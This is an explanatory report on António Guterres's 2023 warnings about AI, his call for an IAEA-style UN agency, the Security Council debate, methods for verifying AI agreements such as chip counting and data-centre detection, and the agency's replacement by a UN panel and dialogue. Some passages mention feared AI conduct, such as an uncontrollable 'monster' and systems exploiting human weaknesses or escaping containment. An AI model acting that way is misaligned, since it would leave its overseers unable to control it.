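# António Guterres's 2023 warnings about AI and his call for a UN agency

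## What Guterres said in June and July 2023

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, has been Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) since January 2017. He spoke about AI at a press briefing in New York on 12 June 2023 and in a speech to the UN Security Council on 18 July, some months after ChatGPT had made generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code) familiar to the public. He told governments to take seriously a warning from AI developers that their own technology might threaten humanity's existence. He also spoke favourably of a UN body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology, sets safety standards and inspects countries to verify that their uses are peaceful. On both occasions he relayed other people's warnings, gave his own opinions and described steps he hoped governments would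 take, and only the steps can be tested against later events.

### Background: the office, the statement and the proposal

A Secretary-General has a large audience but few powers of decision. The UN Charter makes him the organisation's "chief administrative officer", and Article 99, in the United Nations' *Chapter XV*, allows him to bring before the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace. He can appoint staff, convene experts, publish proposals and speak in public, but he cannot make international law or create an agency. Rule 161 of the United Nations' *Rules of procedure*, which repeats a line of the Charter, gives the power to establish subsidiary bodies to the General Assembly, where the 193 Member States sit. The United Nations calls the post "equal parts diplomat and advocate, civil servant and CEO", and warns that a Secretary-General who ignored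 the concerns of Member States would fail.

The warning behind his remarks was almost certainly a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. As given in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as other societal-scale risks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The list in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Angela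 Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

The organisers kept the text short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the gravest risks, and to show how many experts shared that concern. This left the sentence vague, with no probability or date, no account of how AI might cause extinction, and no mention of an institution that could prevent it. The accompanying press release makes clear that the danger lay in "advanced, future AI systems". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed misuse and misinformation separately, as immediate risks.

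OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had proposed an institution eight days earlier. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI could conceivably surpass expert skill in most fields within ten years. They thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than even human-level AI. The authority would cover any project above a set threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed their systems. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme, and individual countries could follow.

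The three also said the agency should concentrate on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. Models below the threshold would need no licence or audit. Altman and his colleagues considered the risks of systems then on the market comparable to those of other internet technologies.

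### The press briefing of 12 June

Guterres was launching a policy brief on disinformation and hate speech, so AI was not the main subject of the briefing. The day's press release, the United Nations' *Launch of Policy Brief on Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* (2023), leads with the "grave global harm" of hate and lies online.

According to the official transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, Guterres opened his prepared statement with AI. He told reporters that the alarm bells over generative AI were deafening, and loudest from the developers who had designed it. "These scientists and experts", he said, had called it an existential threat, "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". He added, "We must take those warnings seriously." Before moving on to social media, he pointed to three proposals the UN was working on: a Global Digital Compact,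 a New Agenda for Peace and an accord on the governance of AI.

He did not name the document he had in mind. A few minutes later, Edith Lederer of the Associated Press asked him about a letter signed by 350 top scientists, which matches the statement of 30 May, and he answered without correcting her. If that was his source, his paraphrase was stronger than the original. The signatories had asked for the risk of extinction to rank among the world's priorities alongside nuclear war, but had not declared the two dangers equal. They were also worried about future systems, whereas Guterres tied the alarm to generative AI, which was already in use. However, the Center for AI Safety had encouraged the nuclear comparison by putting it in the headline of its press release, and Roose had also used the phrase "on a par".

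James Bays of Al Jazeera noted that Guterres had quoted people who ranked AI with nuclear war, while others thought it might cure cancer, and asked for his own view. Guterres began with what he called immense opportunities in health, the environment and education. He then said that "the central question" for him was the possible removal of human agency. People had to remain present in everything built with AI, he said, and the danger was that the world might abandon this principle altogether. He repeated that he took the experts' testimonies seriously, and ended by urging everyone to prevent AI from developing into "a monster that nobody will be able to control".

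That is strong language, and it is close to what many of the signatories feared, since a loss of human control is one way AI might cause a catastrophe. But Guterres was describing an outcome to avoid. He did not say it was likely, and he never said in his own name in the briefing that AI might cause human extinction. His nearest practical example of lost human agency was a weapon that kills without a human decision, which he wanted governments to prohibit.

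In the same answer he insisted that a possible future catastrophe "should not distract us" from what was already happening. He argued that digital platforms were contributing to killings and human rights violations, and that people had lost control of their own data. These present harms were the theme of the day. In the brief he was launching, the United Nations' *Information integrity on digital platforms* (2023), he called the ability of disinformation to undermine established scientific facts on a large scale "an existential risk to humanity", which advances such as generative AI had made worse. Disinformation was therefore the only danger that Guterres called existential on his own authority that day, and most of the signatories would probably have classed it among the lesser, present-day harms.

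Guterres did not mention the agency in his prepared statement. He raised it himself when Lederer asked whether the UN would use its power to convene world leaders, who were due in New York in September, to start a discussion of AI and disinformation. Guterres replied that he would not compete with a summit that a Member State (Britain) had already announced. He said he would appoint a scientific advisory board within days and create a high-level advisory body on AI after the September meetings. He then added that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, if Member States took the initiative.

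Lederer asked Guterres to expand. He repeated that only Member States, not the UN Secretariat, could create such an agency. He said others had discussed the idea on various platforms and he would see it positively. He admired the IAEA as "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also had some regulatory functions, "even if limited", and said the model "could be very interesting". He did not mention inspections, thresholds or limits on deployment, which were the substance of OpenAI's plan.

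Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) presented Guterres's answer as support for a proposal by AI executives, a connection he had left open. He knew of their thinking. When Pamela Falk of CBS News mentioned OpenAI's proposal, he told her that the company's chief executive had recently joined a meeting of the UN's senior managers, together with other experts. But his reply was wary: he said developers were now the first to call for regulation, but it was not clear exactly what some of them meant by it. The word "watchdog" was the newspaper's, and it suggests more policing than Guterres had described.

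Guterres's other remarks in the briefing also suggest that his endorsement was tentative. He doubted that fixed rules could govern such a fast-moving technology, since norms that governments set today would probably be out of date tomorrow. He wanted binding international law for a few red lines, such as autonomous weapons, and for the rest a continuous process in which governments, companies, scientists and civil society would agree on codes and other "soft law". An agency with limited regulatory functions could fit into this approach but was not central to it. Asked about the pause in AI development that some technology executives had called for, he found the idea interesting but thought it would not solve the problem.

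Guterres, by contrast, had planned the advisory body before the extinction statement appeared. In the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), a policy brief dated 25 April, he proposed that Member States establish a body of experts from governments, industry, universities and civil society that would meet regularly and offer recommendations. The brief also relayed another panel's proposal for a fund to support research on existential risks from "ungoverned AI evolution", so the May warnings did not introduce him to the subject. It contained no proposal for an agency, and his public sympathy for something like the IAEA was new in June.

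### The Security Council speech of 18 July

Five weeks later Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. Guterres's prepared speech, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was entirely about AI and much more specific about the dangers than his earlier remarks. He first warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction". He said AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations, and that deepfakes and generated disinformation could inflame conflicts. AI systems might also malfunction or create security risks by accident. He found the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics "deeply alarming".

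He stated all of this as his own assessment, but he attributed the claim of existential risk to AI's developers, as he had in June. He told the Council that generative AI's "creators themselves" had warned of bigger dangers ahead that were "potentially catastrophic and existential". He concluded that governments would be failing present and future generations if they did not act on these risks.

A little later he went a step further than he had in June. He argued that the UN Charter's emphasis on protecting succeeding generations gave the organisation a mandate to bring everyone together against long-term global risks, and said, this time without quoting anyone, that "AI poses just such a risk." This commits him to the view that AI is a long-term danger to the whole world, but not that it might end human life, a difference that matters for anyone who cites him as an authority on extinction.

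His other major text of that month, the United Nations policy brief on security *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), supports the same conclusion. He wrote that unconstrained competition among nuclear powers could end in "human annihilation", while he described AI's potential for harm as unpredictable. In the conclusion he did include "technology run amok" in a list of possible causes of global devastation, after nuclear weapons, climate change, disease and war, and he called that possibility "tangible and increasing". He did not name AI there, though he was almost certainly thinking mainly of it.

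The speech covered institutions more broadly and in more detail than the briefing. Guterres welcomed calls from some Member States for a new UN entity to help govern AI, and besides the IAEA he now offered two other models for it. The first was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency through which 193 countries cooperate on air travel. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it helps governments develop common technical standards, which they then write into their own regulations. The second was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments and is, in its own words, "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive" (IPCC, 2024).

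These are very different bodies. The IAEA sends inspectors, while the climate panel writes reports and cannot regulate anyone. Guterres joined the three with "or" and did not rank them, so a government could accept his proposal and still oppose any form of inspection. In June he had cited only one model, which he praised for combining knowledge with some regulation. His July list also included a precedent for a body that provides knowledge alone.

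He nevertheless gave the new entity more ambitious tasks than any he had mentioned in June. It would help countries get the most out of AI and reduce existing and potential risks. It would "establish and administer" monitoring and governance mechanisms that governments had agreed on. It would gather and share expertise, because governments lacked skilled people, and it could support joint research on AI tools for sustainable development. The expertise and the governance mechanisms correspond to the two features of the IAEA that he had praised at the briefing. The work on benefits and joint research was new and has no counterpart in OpenAI's plan, which was about controlling a small number of very powerful systems. He also acknowledged in passing that AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material.

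It is hard to judge how much importance he gave the entity. *A New Agenda for Peace* mentions only its "possible creation", in the explanatory text. The brief's formal recommendations on AI are for national strategies, international norms on military uses, and a framework to regulate data-driven technology in counter-terrorism. They do not include a new body, and he did not add one when he summarised them for the Council.

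### What events can test

Guterres gave no probability that AI would cause a catastrophe and no date by which it might. Among his sources, the extinction statement also gave neither, and OpenAI's ten-year timeframe referred to what AI might be able to do, not when it might do harm. Events up to the end of 2026 therefore cannot show whether his warning was right. By contrast, most of his expectations for institutions can be checked, because they came with deadlines.

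Guterres could carry out some of these proposals himself, but the rest depended on Member States. He could convene an advisory board, and he intended to issue the code of conduct for digital platforms after consultations, without a vote in the General Assembly, although governments and companies would be free to ignore it.

| Expectation | Deadline | Who had to act | How he put it |
|---|---|---|---|
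| An advisory board reports on options for global AI governance | End of 2023 | Guterres, as convener | An announced plan |
| A new UN entity for AI | None | Member States | He welcomed calls for it |
| Decisions on AI at the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders | 2024 | Member States | An "ideal opportunity" |
| A voluntary code of conduct for digital platforms | Before the Summit of the Future | Guterres to issue it; governments, platforms and advertisers to follow it | A stated intention |
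| A treaty to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control | 2026 | Member States | A formal recommendation |

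## How the warning and the agency proposal were received

Some news reports of the June briefing credited Guterres with a judgement that he had attributed to scientists. Massoud (2023), in *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'*, opened with the nuclear comparison as Guterres's own warning and only further down quoted him attributing it to "scientists and experts". The Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023) made the same error in its headline, though the article's second sentence mentioned that he was citing experts. The German news agency dpa kept the attribution in a report published by the Ghana News Agency as *UN chief says AI danger alarm bells ‘are deafening’* (2023).

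Some accounts also overstated the agency proposal. Guterres's support had been conditional, but Massoud and the Ghana News Agency reported that he had called for a regulatory body, and the Oman Observer reported that the UN was already considering one.

People who feared extinction from AI took notice too. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on existential risk, was titled *UN Secretary General recognises existential threat from AI*. The title went further than Guterres had, but the post quoted his opening remarks at length, including the attribution.

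Critics held that such talk drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. *Nature* made this argument in an editorial on 27 June 2023, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The criticism applies better to the coverage of Guterres than to his own remarks, since he had made much the same point himself. The dpa report described the disinformation brief he was launching as a paper of proposals on how to deal with AI worldwide.

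### The Security Council debate

All fifteen members of the Security Council spoke in the debate of 18 July, after Guterres and two invited experts. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), no member mentioned the IAEA or explicitly endorsed the new UN entity that Guterres had just welcomed.

The experts described the danger to the Council in very different ways. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. He argued that people had found no way to protect themselves from an AI that exploits human weaknesses. He said they had also given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that solving this problem might take decades. He added that existing systems, including generative AI, had no real understanding and were "not truly intelligent". He proposed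 a Security Council working group on AI.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke of misuse, for example to make biological weapons, and of systems whose behaviour their developers could not predict. He did not mention extinction, although the head of his company had signed the May statement. Clark wanted governments to learn to test AI systems, for which no testing standards yet existed. He warned that any approach would fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" and lacked effective measurements. His advice was about regulation in general, but it also applies to an inspectorate, which would need agreement on what to inspect.

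Britain said AI could help states and others in a "reckless quest" for weapons of mass destruction. It wanted to build on existing forums and the AI safety summit it was planning for the autumn, and it did not argue for a new agency. The United States focused on disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses. It described two instruments, voluntary guidelines for companies and a proposed political declaration on military AI. It also said that no Member State should use AI to censor or repress people. Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) put that statement in its opening sentence, beside China's warning about a "runaway horse".

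China supported a central coordinating role for the UN, said many of Guterres's proposals deserved study, and wanted humanity to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". But it also wanted countries to design governance systems to suit their own national conditions, and it accused certain developed countries of forming exclusive clubs to hold back other countries' technology. Russia was the only Security Council member to reject the idea of an agency outright. It opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI", a position close to the one the United States took in 2025. Russia also doubted that the Council was the right place for the discussion, and said experts would probably need years to establish what the risks were.

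Developing countries took different positions. Mozambique came closest to taking up the existential warning, saying that governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed such a risk. Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework in any case, and Gabon asked for rules with control mechanisms and the UN as guarantor. Brazil thought it was too early to view AI mainly as a security matter and preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. Ghana agreed that the work should not be left to the Security Council alone.

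Several delegations wanted some kind of international rules, and many wanted the UN to help make them. Hardly any said who should check that countries obeyed, though such checks are the reason people cite the IAEA as a model.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Researchers were already distinguishing between the jobs a world AI body might do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which Lewis Ho and colleagues published in July 2023, described four models: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. Guterres's proposed entity mixed elements of all four. Only the monitoring resembles the IAEA's nuclear safeguards, which consist of declarations, accounting and inspections.

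A country without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) signs an agreement with the IAEA and declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. The facilities' operators record what arrives, leaves and remains. The IAEA compares these records with the country's reports, and its inspectors visit to count and measure the material and to check the seals and cameras they have left behind. If the figures do not match and the country cannot explain why, the agency's head reports to its 35-country Board of Governors. The IAEA cannot force a country to comply, but the Board can find it in breach and refer it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

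Inspectors need to know how large a discrepancy matters. The IAEA's unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture, so they are not the same as the critical mass. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes a common understanding of the unit as roughly enough for one bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Any government can therefore understand why it matters if a plant cannot account for 8 kilograms of plutonium.

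This takes about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. The system failed before the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities that inspectors were visiting. The IAEA afterwards sought wider access to undeclared sites.

### Three difficulties, and the case for counting chips

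Guterres gave the Council three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already widely available to the public. Unlike nuclear material, AI tools could move around the world "leaving very little trace". And private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

The comparison with nuclear material is weakest because AI models are so easy to copy. Removing 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kilograms short, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so a stock check would find nothing missing. Inspectors also cannot recall a model once its developer has published it and thousands of people have downloaded it. The leading role of companies is a lesser obstacle, since governments can legally require them to keep records and admit inspectors, as they do with private nuclear operators.

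Advocates of inspection reply that an agency could count the hardware instead. Companies train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, on very large numbers of specialised chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the standard case for controlling this computing power: outsiders can detect the space and electricity it uses, suppliers can withhold it, and regulators can measure it. Software and data are harder to detect, withhold and measure.

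The chips also come from very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants such agreements to succeed, but they acknowledge gaps in tracking the chips. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but it had matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular buildings, in a search confined to large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, which would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

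A large data centre is easy to spot. One that uses about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above that level in its test sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government were trying to, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

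AI also has no equivalent of the "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given AI capability requires. Four proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, but the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. Governments would have to keep lowering whichever limit they chose, towards a level at which the data centres involved are hard to find.

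Counting chips therefore addresses part of Guterres's list. It could give inspectors a physical inventory and a way to monitor the largest new training runs, but it does little about models that are already public, which can run on hardware far below any of these limits.

### What inspectors could check today

Human inspectors need the least preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper by Scher and Thiergart, says that physical inspections of data centres could begin immediately if countries granted access. In its 2026 *Summary* of that work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests that inspectors count chips and look for tampering, perhaps under an arrangement like START, the treaty under which Americans and Russians inspected each other's nuclear forces.

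Counting chips does not reveal what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could set these up fairly quickly, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round all three technical methods until much more research is done.

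The human methods may also become less useful over time. A secret AI project today needs researchers, who could reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that once AI can do most of the research, a violator would need only computing power. Hidden data centres, which the paper ranks as the hardest problem, would then be even more dangerous.

Assessments differ somewhat on how close the technical methods for verification are to being ready. In IAPS's fairly optimistic summary of *Verification for International AI Governance*, many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. But the full report, by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), describes a scheme for data centres that first requires countries to build and install special verification devices, along with a data centre that all sides trust. It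 describes much poorer prospects for verifying AI in mobile devices, and especially in weapons.

Ansari examined 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained them. A programme that began in 2026 would therefore reach that point between about 2031 and 2034, and by then chip production may have spread to more countries. Software can already distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperates. Ansari proposes using the IAEA's standard, under which tampering leaves evidence even if nobody can prevent it.

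Export controls may provide practice for verifying an international agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the United States check where its exported chips are by measuring how quickly they respond to a signal from a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick response proves that the chip is near the server. The paper presents these checks as a trial of methods that such an agreement could later adopt.

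### The missing bargain

Even if inspectors had perfect instruments, governments would still need a reason to let them in. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons accept nuclear safeguards and promise not to acquire such weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. No treaty offers anything comparable for AI.

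The five powers gave themselves much easier terms. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA applies safeguards in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States under voluntary agreements, and that its conclusions cover only selected facilities. An AI agency could not copy this arrangement, because the most capable systems are in the United States and China, and exempting the leading powers would exclude most of what the agency was meant to monitor. It would have to routinely inspect the strongest countries' most valuable technology, which the IAEA has never done. This seems a more serious weakness in the analogy than any of the three that Guterres named.

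The IAEA grew out of an American offer to share peaceful nuclear technology and opened in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the NPT. Supporters can take some consolation from this, because an AI body could likewise begin by sharing expertise and benefits and add inspectors later, if governments ever agreed on what to inspect.

Others have proposed trade as a substitute bargain. Haydn Belfield, whose plan Ansari summarises, would pair an agency modelled on the IAEA with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify whole countries, much as ICAO audits their aviation oversight. Members could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export chips to those countries. Both schemes would give governments a reason to join, but China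 would see them as much like the exclusive clubs it denounced in the Council. Russia told the same meeting that it would not accept rules imposed from outside.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that verification can create a common interest where none exists. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough parity, since each side knew the other could destroy it. A country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has little reason to let a rival monitor its progress. Inspections also expose secrets, not only violations. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

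Past practice suggests something smaller than a world agency. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms from two-party agreements, and this was also the most common arrangement in agreements among many countries. *Who Watches?* recommends bilateral oversight of AI laboratories first, with an international inspectorate as a long-term aim. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also start with the two leading powers, and say that practical arrangements even between these two need more research and testing.

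The US and Chinese governments are discussing a more limited step. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they agreed in September 2026 to continue talks on AI safety, and that they are considering a proposal to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would not need inspectors or an agency, and Ghana had suggested something similar at the Security Council three years earlier.

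## How the agency became a panel and a dialogue, 2023 to 2025

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, four months after he had announced it to reporters. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. They included Yi Zeng, who had warned the Security Council of extinction in July, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk. Mira Murati of OpenAI, which had proposed an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, was also a member.

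The terms of reference for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, reprinted in its *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), explicitly allowed the members' second report to make "detailed recommendations on the functions, form, and timelines" for an agency. But they also told the members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect the prerogatives of countries, regions and industry. It would have been hard to design a strong inspectorate within those limits.

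The UN AI Advisory Body published its first report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), on 21 December 2023, ten days before the deadline. The body put off choosing an institution and listed seven functions that global governance of AI would need. The first five concerned assessing the technology, aligning rules and standards, and spreading the benefits. The sixth was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses, and the seventh was compliance and accountability. These last two are close to the monitoring and governance mechanisms that Guterres had wanted a new UN entity to administer. In the accompanying press release, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) called the functions tasks for "a potential institution" and wrote of developing binding norms on accountability.

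### The final report

The members published their final report on 19 September 2024, after consulting more than 2,000 people. They concluded that there was a "global governance deficit" in AI. To illustrate it, they counted the countries that had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none.

The first figure is less striking than it looks, because the seven countries are the members of the G7 and one of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. No other country could have been part of all seven. The second figure is better evidence, since the 118 countries included 48 of Africa's 54 and none of the 29 in the UN's Western group.

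The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made seven recommendations. The first two were a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments and other parties. It also recommended an exchange for the bodies that write AI standards, a network of training centres, a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power and data, and a framework of common rules for training data. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate this work.

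The report devotes very little space to the fear of extinction. The members had met people "wary of darker futures, of division and unemployment, and even extinction", and a footnote links to the Center for AI Safety's statement. They did not know whether the hopeful or the dark future was more likely, and chose to focus on near-term opportunities and risks.

### "An international AI agency?"

The members discussed Guterres's idea separately at the end, under the heading "An international AI agency?", but did not recommend creating one. They wrote that their consultations had shown that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that Member States had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. Only the first reason concerns the merits of an agency. They also said they had looked for what the UN could realistically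 achieve within a year, which would rule out an inspectorate regardless of its merits.

They still examined the possible models at some length. They reached much the same view of the IAEA as the outside scholars who had studied the analogy. They noted that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and expected AI weapons to be neither.

ICAO and its maritime counterpart were also imperfect models, because they deal with established technologies whose civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones, unlike those of general-purpose AI. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was a better model for pooling money, talent and equipment, though the members thought AI needed a more distributed arrangement than experimental physics. They also considered two financial bodies that operate without a treaty. One, the Financial Action Task Force, sets standards against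 money-laundering and has members review each other's compliance, so a country that falls short harms its reputation.

The members advised against spending too long on which of these bodies AI governance should resemble. They preferred to ask which functions it needed, and listed six that an agency might perform:

- developing and spreading standards for AI safety
- monitoring systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave violations of human rights
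- receiving and investigating reports of incidents and misuse
- verifying that countries comply with their international obligations
- coordinating accountability, emergency responses and remedies for harm
- promoting cooperation on peaceful uses

This is a more demanding job description than any Guterres had given. It includes verification, which he had never explicitly requested.

The members thought such an agency might become necessary if the risks of AI grew "more serious, and more concentrated". They suggested three possible thresholds: developers being on the way to building systems that nobody could control or contain, someone deploying systems that could not be traced to any person, company or state, and AI showing signs of emerging superintelligence, which they said was absent from the systems of 2024.

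These conditions are sensible but loose. The members didn't propose how to measure them and made nobody responsible for announcing that AI had crossed a threshold. They also recognized the main objection to their approach, that AI moves so fast that a response might "come too late" if governments waited for a threat to appear. They therefore proposed a "watching brief", under which the scientific panel could commission research on whether an agency was needed, as part of its quarterly digests, and governments could use the policy dialogue to tell each other about serious AI incidents. The case for postponing the agency thus depended partly on giving the panel and the dialogue these duties.

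*The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), by Global Partners Digital, argued that the advisory body's final report had lost the ambition of its interim report. The organisation, which works on human rights and digital policy, had supported the body's members during their work and liked some of the proposals. The interim report had started from the functions that governance required, but the organisation thought the final one filled gaps in the existing patchwork and felt like a "plug-in". It wanted the UN to establish risk monitoring and common standards before widening access to AI. It also feared that a central office, probably in New York, would give civil society fewer openings than the UN's scattered forums did.

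It did not call for an agency, and the concern it raises about centralisation would apply even more to one. But its main criticism is fair. Monitoring and compliance were two of the seven functions in December 2023, and by September 2024 the members had moved most of that work into a discussion of what governments might do later.

### What governments took up

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, by consensus at the Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024. The final report had come out only three days earlier, so diplomats must have negotiated most of the text without it. A slide presentation by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, also called *Governing AI for Humanity*, quotes the passages that match the body's recommendations. The leaders committed to establish a scientific panel and start a global dialogue. On the fund, they asked Guterres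 to develop options for voluntary financing. They also asked him to propose an office that would build on his technology envoy's existing staff, and they encouraged standards organisations to work together.

The General Assembly then spent eleven months on the details, in talks led by Costa Rica and Spain. The June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) described the resolution as focusing on AI "in the non-military domain". The July version extended that limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue themselves, and the final text kept that wording. Guterres had first presented his new entity to the Security Council in a speech about AI's dangers to peace, but the two resulting bodies are not allowed to deal with military AI.

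The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, took this as a sign of broad international support. The lack of a vote shows at least that no country wanted to force one, which is easier to understand given how little the resolution demands of anyone.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees are ineligible. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China together can have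 at most four seats.

The Panel's main task is to write an annual report that synthesises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It may add thematic briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is almost how the IPCC describes its own work. Governments had chosen the least powerful of the three models Guterres offered the Security Council in 2023. The resolution does not entitle the Panel to test AI systems or to demand information from the companies that make them. The Panel does have more freedom than the IPCC in one respect, because the resolution does not require governments to approve its summary line by line.

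The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN meeting. It alternates between Geneva, where the first meeting was due in 2026, and New York. Governments and other parties discuss subjects such as safe and trustworthy AI, shortages of skills and computing power in developing countries, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. The two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, usually produce a summary. The second pair of co-chairs must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the General Assembly's 2027–28 session, when governments may also decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue on their present terms.

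The table compares the final report with resolution 79/325. The third column lists what the resolution omits, though the Compact had separately started work on the fund and the office.

| Recommended in 2024 | Agreed in 2025 | Left out |
|---|---|---|
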